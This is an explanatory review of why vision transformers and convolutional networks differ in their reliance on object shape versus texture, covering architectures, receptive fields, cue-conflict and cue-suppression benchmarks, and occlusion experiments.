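# Why vision transformers and convolutional networks differ in their use of shape and texture

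## How convolutional networks and vision transformers process an image

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) are two kinds of neural network used to recognise what an image shows. A CNN applies the same small learned filters at every position of the image. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them through self-attention, an operation taken from language models. Both can learn to name the object in a photograph with high accuracy. ViTs often depend somewhat more on the object's shape, meaning its contours, while CNNs often depend somewhat more on its texture, meaning a surface pattern such as fur or brickwork whose statistics stay the same from place to place.

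In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both shape and texture indicate a cat, so a correct answer does not show which one the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated these cues by creating cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its top three guesses did not include any kind of cat. Across 1,280 such images, humans chose the shape class in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

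Training can change how often a network answers by shape, even when its architecture stays the same. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in random styles so that texture no longer predicts the class, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. Architecture can also affect this share. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) that several ViTs gave a larger share of shape answers than a ResNet did. So if one network answers "cat" and another "elephant", the cause may be how they process the image, how they were trained, or both.

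Most of the evidence comes from networks trained or tested on ImageNet-1k, the dataset of an annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The dataset has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes cover animals, plants, foods, tools and places such as lakesides, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). "Accuracy" below means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. The usual input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

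### The image in a convolutional network

A convolutional filter is a small grid of learned weights. The network lays the grid over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the value under it, adds the products and stores the sum. Then it moves the grid along and repeats. For a filter with side $k$ and an input with $C$ channels (three for a colour image), the output at position $(i,j)$ is

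$$y(i,j)=\sum_{a=1}^{k}\sum_{b=1}^{k}\sum_{c=1}^{C} w(a,b,c)\,x(i+a,\,j+b,\,c).$$

The weights $w$ do not depend on $i$ or $j$, so a filter that responds to a stripe in one corner responds to the same stripe anywhere else, and the response moves with the stripe.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50. The network's first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, which turns a 224 by 224 image into a 112 by 112 grid with 64 values at each position. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid to 56 by 56. Sixteen blocks follow, in four stages. Each block has one 3 by 3 convolution between two 1 by 1 convolutions, and a shortcut adds the block's input to its output. Across the stages, the grid shrinks to 7 by 7 and the number of values per position grows to 2,048.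 The network then averages over the 49 remaining positions, and a linear layer turns the average into 1,000 class scores. Averaging discards the position of each feature, so the features must already encode any spatial arrangement that matters for the classification.

How much arrangement a feature can contain depends on its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. A single 3 by 3 filter covers three pixels in each direction. Stack a second on top and its outermost inputs each reach one pixel further, so the pair covers 5 by 5; three cover 7 by 7. With $n$ such layers, all moving one pixel at a time, the width is

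$$r_n = 1+2n.$$

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, preferred stacks of this kind to single large filters partly because they are cheaper. Three 3 by 3 layers with $C$ channels need $27C^2$ weights, and one 7 by 7 layer needs $49C^2$. But growth by two pixels per layer is slow: it would take 112 layers to span 224 pixels. Practical networks speed it up by moving some filters more than one pixel at a time. If layer $l$ has filter width $k_l$ and step $s_l$, the general formula, which Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, is

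$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .$$

Every halving of the grid doubles what each later filter adds. For ResNet-50 the sum runs as follows.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Output grid | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| First 7×7 convolution | 112×112 | 7 |
| Pooling and stage 1 (3 blocks) | 56×56 | 35 |
| Stage 2 (4 blocks) | 28×28 | 99 |
| Stage 3 (6 blocks) | 14×14 | 291 |
| Stage 4 (3 blocks) | 7×7 | 483 |

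In a ResNet-50, the receptive field becomes wider than the image in the fourth block of stage 3, so the last units can, in principle, use information from a whole cat.

In practice, the outer pixels of a unit's receptive field have little effect on its output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's output changes when each input pixel changes slightly, and found that the effect is roughly Gaussian, with its peak at the centre. Central pixels have more effect because they reach the output by more paths. With three stacked filters of width three along a single line of pixels, the centre pixel has seven paths to the output and the pixel at either end has one. For $n$ layers of filters of width $k$ with equal weights, the standard deviation of this distribution is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$, so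 it grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth. Forty-eight layers of 3 by 3 filters without downsampling have a theoretical field 97 pixels wide and a standard deviation under six pixels. Downsampling widens the effective field, shortcuts narrow it, and Luo and colleagues also saw it grow during training.

### The image in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches. The model first cuts the image into $N = HW/P^2$ patches, where $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width and $P$ is the side of a patch. A 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map, the patch embedding $E$, turns these into the patch's token, which is also a vector of 768 numbers. This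 step is a convolution whose 16 by 16 pixel filters move 16 pixels at a time, so they never overlap.

Two additions come next. The network puts an extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens, and adds to every token a learned position embedding:

$$z_0=[\,x_{\text{class}};\;x^1E;\;x^2E;\;\dots;\;x^{196}E\,]+E_{\text{pos}}.$$

Without $E_{\text{pos}}$, the order of the patches would not affect the network's prediction. At the start of training, the position embeddings contain no information about the layout of the image, so the network has to learn it from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and that rows and columns were visible in the pattern.

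The 197 tokens then pass through twelve identical layers, each with a self-attention step and a per-token step. In self-attention, learned linear maps compute a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every token $i$. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value flows in:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h}\right)},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j}A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

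In matrix form this is $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h})\,v$. The softmax makes each token's weights positive and makes them sum to one. Each layer of ViT-B runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel, with vectors of length $D_h = 64$, and then mixes their results with a linear map. The model computes attention weights anew for each image, and they depend on what the two patches contain, whereas a convolutional filter's weights are fixed after training and depend only on relative position.

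The per-token step is a small two-layer network that widens each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers and brings it back to 768. It processes each token separately, so patches exchange information only through attention. Both this step and attention have shortcuts that add the input back to the output. After the twelfth layer, a classifier uses only the class token, not the other 196 tokens. Touvron, Cord and colleagues point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) that the training signal enters only through the class token, which forces attention to carry information between it and the patches.

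In a ViT, any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, whereas a unit in the first layer of ResNet-50 covers a window seven pixels wide. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image trained ViTs attend by averaging the distance between patches, weighted by attention. Some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others in the same layers attended mainly to nearby patches, much like small convolutional filters. The average distance rose with depth.

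### The models that appear in the comparisons

Of the seven names that recur in this literature, five refer to architectures or variants of an architecture, and the other two, CLIP and DINOv2, are mainly training methods.

- ResNet is the family of CNNs with shortcuts described above; the number in a name such as ResNet-50 counts its layers.
- ConvNeXt is a CNN that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built by moving a ResNet step by step towards a transformer's design, with 7 by 7 filters and no attention.
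- ViT is the plain vision transformer, in sizes Base, Large and Huge.
- DeiT, the model of Touvron and colleagues, has the ViT architecture, with a training procedure that works on ImageNet-1k alone and an optional extra token that learns to copy the answers of a "teacher" network.
- Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, starts from 4-pixel patches and shrinks its grid in stages as a CNN does.
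- CLIP, from OpenAI, learns by matching images to their captions, and its image network can be either a ResNet or a ViT.
- DINOv2, from Meta, is a family of ViTs that learn from images without any labels.

### Four candidate causes

Recognising an object's overall shape takes information from a wider area than recognising its texture, so attention range is an obvious candidate for explaining why the two families differ. Tuli and colleagues argue that the local connections of a CNN can lose global context and so favour texture. Geirhos and colleagues provide some support with BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields stay small through every layer. A BagNet with a receptive field of only 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. When both were trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet,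 where texture is uninformative, the BagNet scored 10.0% and ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. Short-range information is therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, but works poorly when texture doesn't help. If range also explains the gap between the two families, then restricting a ViT's attention to small neighbourhoods should make it rely more on texture, Swin should rely less on shape than ViT, and larger filters should make a CNN rely more on shape.

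The difference may instead come from patching. A ViT compresses each 16 by 16 pixel square in one linear step, with no overlap between neighbours, while a CNN builds up fine detail through several layers of overlapping filters. Patching may make fine texture harder to use, or train the network to treat an image as a collection of separate pieces. If patching explains the difference, a CNN with a patch-style first layer should use shape more, a ViT with a convolutional first layer should use it less, and changing the patch size should also have an effect.

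The smoothing hypothesis is based on the softmax formula, which makes attention weights positive and sum to one. Each head therefore outputs an average of value vectors, and averaging reduces the differences between tokens. A convolutional filter can have negative weights, so it can detect differences, as an edge detector does. If attention acts as a blur, fine variation should fade with depth in a ViT, and counteracting the blur should restore its use of texture. The architecture gives two reasons to doubt this. Shortcuts carry the unaveraged tokens forward, and the averaging is across patches, so texture inside a single patch can survive in its token.

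The last possible explanation is the training recipe, which is separate from the architecture. The recipe consists of the data, image augmentations, objective, regularisation and schedule, and it changed at about the time ViTs arrived. Training on Stylized ImageNet raised ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% shape answers, which shows that training can greatly increase a network's use of shape without attention layers. Stylized ImageNet is an extreme case, though, and few networks are trained on it. If ordinary recipes explain the gap, a CNN and a ViT trained with the same recipe should use shape to a similar degree, and two networks with the same architecture but different recipes should differ.

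### Why two downloaded models cannot settle the question

If the original ViT-B/16 gives more shape answers than the original ResNet-50, the cause could be any of several differences between them. The models differ in range, patching and the use of softmax averaging, and also in training and size. Kaiming He and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.28 million images with plain stochastic gradient descent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained their models on larger collections, such as the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, with the Adam optimiser and batches sixteen times as large. They then usually fine-tuned the models at a resolution of 384 pixels, which gives 576 patches instead of 196. ViT-B has 86 million parameters, while Touvron and colleagues treat DeiT-S, with 22 million, as the counterpart of ResNet-50.

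The comparison by Tuli and colleagues is better than this one because their ResNet and ViTs were trained on the same two datasets. But the models still differ in range, patching and averaging, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

Researchers can separate causes by changing one thing at a time, as Liu and colleagues did for accuracy. A newer training recipe alone raised ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8%. With that recipe held fixed, a patch-style first layer moved a modified ResNet from 79.4% to 79.5%, and at a later step, widening the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 moved it from 79.9% to 80.6%. The recipe therefore improved accuracy more than either of those two design changes, though shape use may not follow the same pattern. The parts of a ViT are hard to vary alone, even in careful experiments. Halving the patch side to 8 pixels, for instance, also raises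 the number of patches from 196 to 784, so each attention step averages over four times as many tokens.

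## How large the difference is and how it is measured

Most measurements of how much a network uses shape are based on the 1,280 cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, so how they made and scored those images affects nearly every comparison between ViTs and CNNs.

### Making and scoring the cue-conflict images

The images cover 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and clock. For shapes, Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten per category. For textures, they used 48 images, three per category. An animal's texture was usually a full-frame patch of its skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface pattern, so its "texture" was a picture filled with bottles. They kept only source images that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that a wrong answer on a combined image could not be due to a network's failure to recognise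 one of the sources.

To combine a shape with a texture they used iterative style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016. The method runs both source pictures through a CNN and then adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step towards two goals. One goal is to reproduce the object picture's features at each position, which preserves the layout. The other is to reproduce the texture picture's Gram matrix. If $F_c(p)$ is the response of feature $c$ at position $p$, the entries of this matrix are

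$$G_{cd}=\sum_{p}F_c(p)\,F_d(p).$$

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. Of the 160 × 48 = 7,680 possible pairs, 1,280 were made, 80 per category.

A simpler test is to remove texture altogether. The CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. But these pictures look very unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, so unfamiliarity alone could explain the failures. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because their statistics are more natural.

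People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories. The score is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}},$$

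where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard to recognise for people and networks alike.

In the same study, three older CNNs scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet), compared with 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. CNNs therefore differed from one another by up to 26 percentage points before anyone tested a ViT.

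### The first comparisons with vision transformers

In 2021 Tuli and colleagues tested four ViTs (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32) and one CNN on the cue-conflict images. The CNN was BiT-M-R50x1, a version of ResNet-50 from Google's Big Transfer project. All five models had been trained on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-1k. The ViTs had a higher shape bias than the CNN, but the paper plots the values without printing them, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

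They then fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and the ResNet on ImageNet images altered with rotations, cut-out rectangles, edge filtering, blur, colour distortion and noise. Shape bias rose in both networks. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, more so for the ResNet. They used different schedules for the two networks, with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.03, so the experiment can't show which architecture responds more to such training.

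The same study compared the networks' mistakes with people's. The ViTs were closer to people in which categories they got wrong, but the ResNet was closer when the comparison included what each image was mistaken for. Tuli and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by pointing out that the measure of shape bias counts only mistakes that match the texture, and most mistakes do not.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which has nearly the same number of parameters. After ordinary ImageNet training, DeiT-S had the higher shape bias. Model size therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the training recipe still could, because DeiT training uses much heavier augmentation than the original ResNet-50 training did.

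They also trained the ViT DeiT-S on Stylized ImageNet, this time without augmentation. Its shape bias reached 93%, compared with the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues had reported for a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell further, to 52.5%, compared with 60.2% for the ResNet-50.

### What the ratio leaves out

A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as a network that recognises them in 80% and 20%:

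$$\frac{8}{8+2}=\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8 .$$

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish shape bias from shape sensitivity, which is how well a network recognises shape. Shape bias can therefore rise simply because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

One of the real cases in their tables is a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, which uses images containing small changes designed to cause errors. Its shape bias was 90%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 stayed below 20%. But on bare contour drawings the adversarially trained network did worse, scoring 0.43 against 0.56 on a scale where 1 means that the correct class always comes first. Someone who looked only at the cue-conflict score would have concluded that this training had made the network much better at shape.

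Another weakness of the ratio is that it ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all their classes, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so the ratio ignored three quarters of the images. Restricting the choice to the benchmark's categories raises the two figures to 20% and 30%, but a network whose first guess is "rabbit" may then get credit for "cat" because "rabbit" isn't on the list. The human participants also chose from 16 categories, which is the reason for the restriction, but it makes scores from different papers hard to compare. AlexNet has a shape bias of 42.9% in the original study, 26% in Kim and colleagues' restricted version, and 20% in their unrestricted one.

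### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the style-transfer test images. Along with texture, style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline, as in a boat whose surface consists of chair parts. The texture also fills the background, so it covers far more of the picture than the contours do. That alone will tend to make a CNN that pools evidence over all positions answer by texture. The icons in the human experiment were silhouettes, which may have biased unsure participants towards shape. More generally, they argue that a forced choice shows which cue is more conspicuous, and that a network may depend heavily on a different cue when it classifies ordinary photographs.

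The icons can only affect the human score, but the backgrounds might also affect the comparison between architectures. ResNet-50 weights all 49 positions of its last grid equally, whereas the class token of a ViT can draw more on some patches than on others. If a ViT gave more weight to the patches showing the object, less of the competing texture would influence its output, and its shape bias would rise even if it were no better at using contours.

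Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue and record how much accuracy survives:

$$\text{retained accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on original images}} .$$

Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces suppresses global shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, suppresses local shape as well. A bilateral filter suppresses texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. The test set has 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. Twenty people completed the human version, in which each image appeared for 200 milliseconds and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This time the participants chose from a list of category names instead of icons, and they could answer "not clear".

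| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| ConvMixer | 92% | 44% | 82% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% |

A low figure means the network depends heavily on the suppressed cue. The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. A further experiment on ordinary photographs supports this conclusion. When they suppressed two cues at once, a ResNet-50 scored highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and almost zero with only colour.

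The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks because the two treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a bilateral filter with almost the same settings left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape signal. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. A mild loss of texture did less damage than a severe loss of shape, which is weak evidence about which of the two a CNN needs more. The experiment does not support a claim as strong as the paper's title.

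Comparisons between networks are safer, since every network was tested on the same altered images. The largest change came from the training recipe, which alone raised ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% with local shape suppressed. The plain ViT was barely higher, at 64%. With texture suppressed, the ViT led the retrained ResNet-50 by five points. DeiT and Swin retained clearly more than either of these when the pieces were small. But they have about 87 million parameters, compared with ResNet-50's 26 million, and every network except the basic ResNet-50 was downloaded already trained, with its own training history. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some had been trained on similarly damaged images, since Cutout, a common augmentation that blanks out squares, resembles shuffled patches. ConvMixer, a CNN that starts by cutting the image into patches, kept only 44%, so a modern design does not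 guarantee tolerance.

Shuffling an object's parts hurt the transformers no more than it hurt the retrained ResNet-50, and it hurt DeiT and Swin clearly less. If ViTs depended more on how the parts are arranged, shuffling should have hurt them more, so these results also fit poorly with the usual summary that ViTs use shape where CNNs use texture. By this measure, the transformers depend less on any single cue, which is different from preferring shape when two cues disagree.

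### Cleaner conflicts with three-dimensional models

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, kept the conflict between shape and texture but improved the images. They rendered 100 computer models of objects from ten categories, each from 12 directions. They covered every view with each of 100 textures, ten from each category, including the object's own. The texture covered only the object, and the background was black. They made two sets of 120,000 images each. One set preserved the shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other, and the other showed a flat outline filled with texture.

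ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the flat images and 69% on the images with shading. The same architecture had a shape bias of 22% on the original cue-conflict images. The new test differs in several ways, including its categories, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the background. Still, the size of a CNN's supposed texture preference evidently depends a great deal on the images used to measure it. Averaged over five networks, accuracy on the flat images was 35% for shape and 27% for texture. With shading, it was 46% for shape and 19% for texture.

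The ViT was the least texture-biased of the five networks and Swin, the other transformer, was the most. Three differently trained versions of ResNet-50 fell between them. Swin was the only network that gave more texture than shape answers on the flat images. Cutler and colleagues suggest that Swin's local attention windows may favour local cues. They also point out that the ViT had trained on about 300 times as many images, from Google's private JFT-300M collection, so the ranking can't separate the effect of attention range from that of training data.

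People were far more accurate than every network. When asked, they correctly named the shape in 87% of flat images and 92% of shaded ones, and the texture in 56% of flat ones. Shading made no difference to people when an object appeared from a typical angle, but it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% when the angle was unusual. The networks gained more from shading at typical angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. If so, some of the network answers counted as shape answers are really matches to familiar light and dark areas.

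Retraining only the last layer of the ViT raised its shape accuracy on the shaded images from 62% to 97.7%. Its existing features must therefore have contained enough information about shape, at least for the 100 models used in both the training and test images.

### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Each image contains only one cue, so shape and texture never conflict. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, supply shapes. A program finds the object, blurs its interior to remove surface detail and draws the remaining contours in white on black. The other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, supply textures. For these, the program cuts patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranges them.

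The score depends on how high the network ranks the correct class among all its classes. If $r_i$ is that rank for image $i$, then over the $N$ shape images

$$\text{shape sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

For shape sensitivity, a correct class ranked first adds 1, one ranked second adds 1/2, and one ranked hundredth adds 1/100. Texture sensitivity applies the same formula to the texture images. The two are calculated separately, so a network can score well or badly on both. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two gives the network's relative preference for shape.

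People identified these pictures much more reliably than cue-conflict images, naming 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, compared with 78% and 42%. Participants also agreed with each other more. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for cue-conflict images. So people often cannot name the texture in a cue-conflict image even when asked to, and part of their 95.9% shape bias may reflect textures that are hard to identify.

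The main architectural finding is that Swin and CMT were both more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. CMT is a transformer that combines convolutions with attention across the whole image. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the way both designs build up from local detail to the whole image, and say that the advantage does not appear in cue-conflict scores. The table gives the values, with the preference ratio calculated from the first two columns. For the cue-conflict scores, each network could choose among all 1,000 classes.

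| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 19% |
| ViT-S | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 27% |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 34% |
| Swin-S | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 21% |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 24% |
| CMT-S | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 32% |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 33% |

For Swin, the two benchmarks disagree less than the paper suggests. Swin is better than ViT at both shape and texture, but its advantage is larger for texture, so its preference for shape is slightly lower than ViT's on REFINED-BIAS too. Cue conflict does not show that Swin is better at both, because a ratio cannot measure absolute sensitivity. CMT is a better example of a failure of the cue-conflict images, because its preference for shape is clearly higher than ViT's on REFINED-BIAS but not on cue conflict.

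In the table, ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.56, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for the ViTs. Kim and colleagues warn against taking this gap at face value, because their CNNs were trained with random cropping only, while the transformers also had augmentations that mix images or mask parts of them. When they tested ResNet-50 models trained with eight modern recipes that include such augmentations, shape sensitivity rose to between 0.74 and 0.85, so training is enough to bring ResNet-50 level with the plain ViTs or above them.

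Among the CNNs with the simpler training, shape sensitivity rose with the width of the receptive field (rank correlation 0.94). A BagNet with a receptive field 9 pixels wide scored lowest, at 0.05. These networks also differ in depth and design, so the correlation supports the idea that receptive field width matters but doesn't isolate its effect.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses, most of which come from its choice of categories. Its shapes and textures belong to different objects, so a network that recognizes hourglasses better than strawberries will appear to prefer shape. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark by checking that it measures a stronger shape preference after four kinds of training that should increase it. It did so with the chosen categories. When they repeated the check with categories where neither cue dominates, none of the four effects was statistically significant,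 and adversarial training had an effect where they expected none. They take this as a reason to select distinctive categories, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the results extend to the many ImageNet classes in which shape and texture both matter.

Pictures of white lines on black are also unfamiliar to the networks, and Geirhos and colleagues had moved away from testing CNNs on such pictures for that reason. The CNNs still named 46% of these shapes correctly, far more than their 4% on cue-conflict images. But training recipes that distort colours and mask regions may help a network recognise unusual pictures in general, which would raise its score here even if it used shape no more than before in photographs.

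### A prediction about edges that failed

If ViTs are better at using shape, they should do well on images that keep their edges but lose their texture. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. He altered images heavily while ensuring that one network, a ResNet-18, still gave the original label. At a moderate strength of alteration, a measure of texture similarity fell to zero, while a measure of edge preservation was 0.45 out of 1. He predicted that a ViT would recognise the altered images better than a second CNN would.

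The ViT retained a smaller share of its clean-image accuracy than the second CNN did. The difference was 0.08 to 0.11 at every strength from 2.5 to 16, the top of the scale.

This is only weak evidence against a simple rule that ViTs are better with edges. The ViT was tiny, with 1.8 million parameters and 83.2% accuracy on clean images, and the expectation that it would favour shape came from studies of other, mostly far larger models. The surviving edges may have been of little use to any model, since a classifier trained only on edge maps fell from 60% accuracy on clean images to 19% at the moderate strength and to chance at the highest. The alterations also served to keep one CNN's answer unchanged, and a second CNN may pick up the same artificial signal more readily than a ViT does.

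### The size and kind of difference left to explain

In Kim and colleagues' results on the cue-conflict images, the two plain ViTs score 8 and 14 points higher than ResNet-50, a modest lead. ResNet-101, a deeper CNN of the same family, scores 27%, the same as ViT-S. InceptionV3, also a CNN, scores 56%, well above the ViT, Swin and CMT models in the table. All of these models are far below people, who score 96%.

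The training recipe affects the two kinds of measure differently. Modern training brought ResNet-50 level with the ViTs in shape sensitivity and, in the suppression test, to within two points of the plain ViT on local shape and five on texture. But it did not raise the cue-conflict score. With the choice of classes restricted, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% under its old recipe and between 19% and 22% under the eight new ones. The new recipes made the network better at using shape, and usually texture too, but left the balance between the two roughly unchanged.

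The best-supported difference between plain ViTs and CNNs is how much weight they give texture when it contradicts shape. There is much less evidence that ViTs recognise shapes better. The textured backgrounds of the test images could explain part of the difference in texture weighting, and Swin, which is also a transformer, mostly lacks this difference. None of these tests isolates the arrangement of parts over a whole object. The Configural Shape Score measures this by using the same pieces in different arrangements. DeiT and Swin also do better on shuffled images than ResNet-50, even when it is trained with the modern recipe, and this advantage needs a separate explanation.

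## What tolerance of occlusion and patch shuffling shows

Many transformers keep more of their accuracy than CNNs when image patches are missing or out of order, and the gap on missing patches is much wider than the gap in shape bias. Experiments with missing patches give little support to the common explanation that attention across the whole image lets a ViT capture an object's overall structure, and experiments with shuffled patches count against it. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions this explanation. If it were right, tolerance of damage would be further evidence that ViTs use shape.

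### Hiding patches

Naseer and colleagues tested occlusion with PatchDrop, which blacks out some of the 196 squares in ViT-B/16's patch grid. Random PatchDrop picks the squares by chance, salient PatchDrop removes those with the most foreground, and non-salient PatchDrop removes those with the least. To locate the foreground, the team measured how much each position contributes to the last-layer class token of DINO, a ViT trained without labels. In the salient and non-salient versions, "50%" means half of the foreground information, which may lie in only a tenth of the pixels.

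DeiT-S classified about 70% of images correctly when a random half of the squares in each image were black. ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-B still scored 37% with 90% of the squares black. ViTs also did much better than ResNet-50 when the missing squares were mainly foreground or mainly background.

The same study compared each network's final features before and after masking. For ResNet-50 these are the values that enter the last linear layer, and for a ViT they are the final class token. With $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ as the two sets of $n$ features, each shifted to mean zero and scaled to standard deviation one, the correlation is

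$$\text{corr}(u,v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat u_i\,\hat v_i .$$

A value of 1 means that masking left the pattern of features unchanged, and 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated.

| Squares removed at random | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

ResNet-50's features change almost completely when a quarter of the image goes black. DeiT-S identifies most objects from half an image, so a lack of information can't explain the change.

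### Why ResNet-50 fails on half-black images

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16 by 16 pixel squares from 10,000 validation images. As more squares were blacked out, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the mask more than the photograph. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. A ViT-S usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class.

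The ViT had an advantage in this comparison. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the missing squares, while ResNet-50 had to process black pixels. When they gave the ViT black squares too, it did somewhat worse but was still much less affected than ResNet-50.

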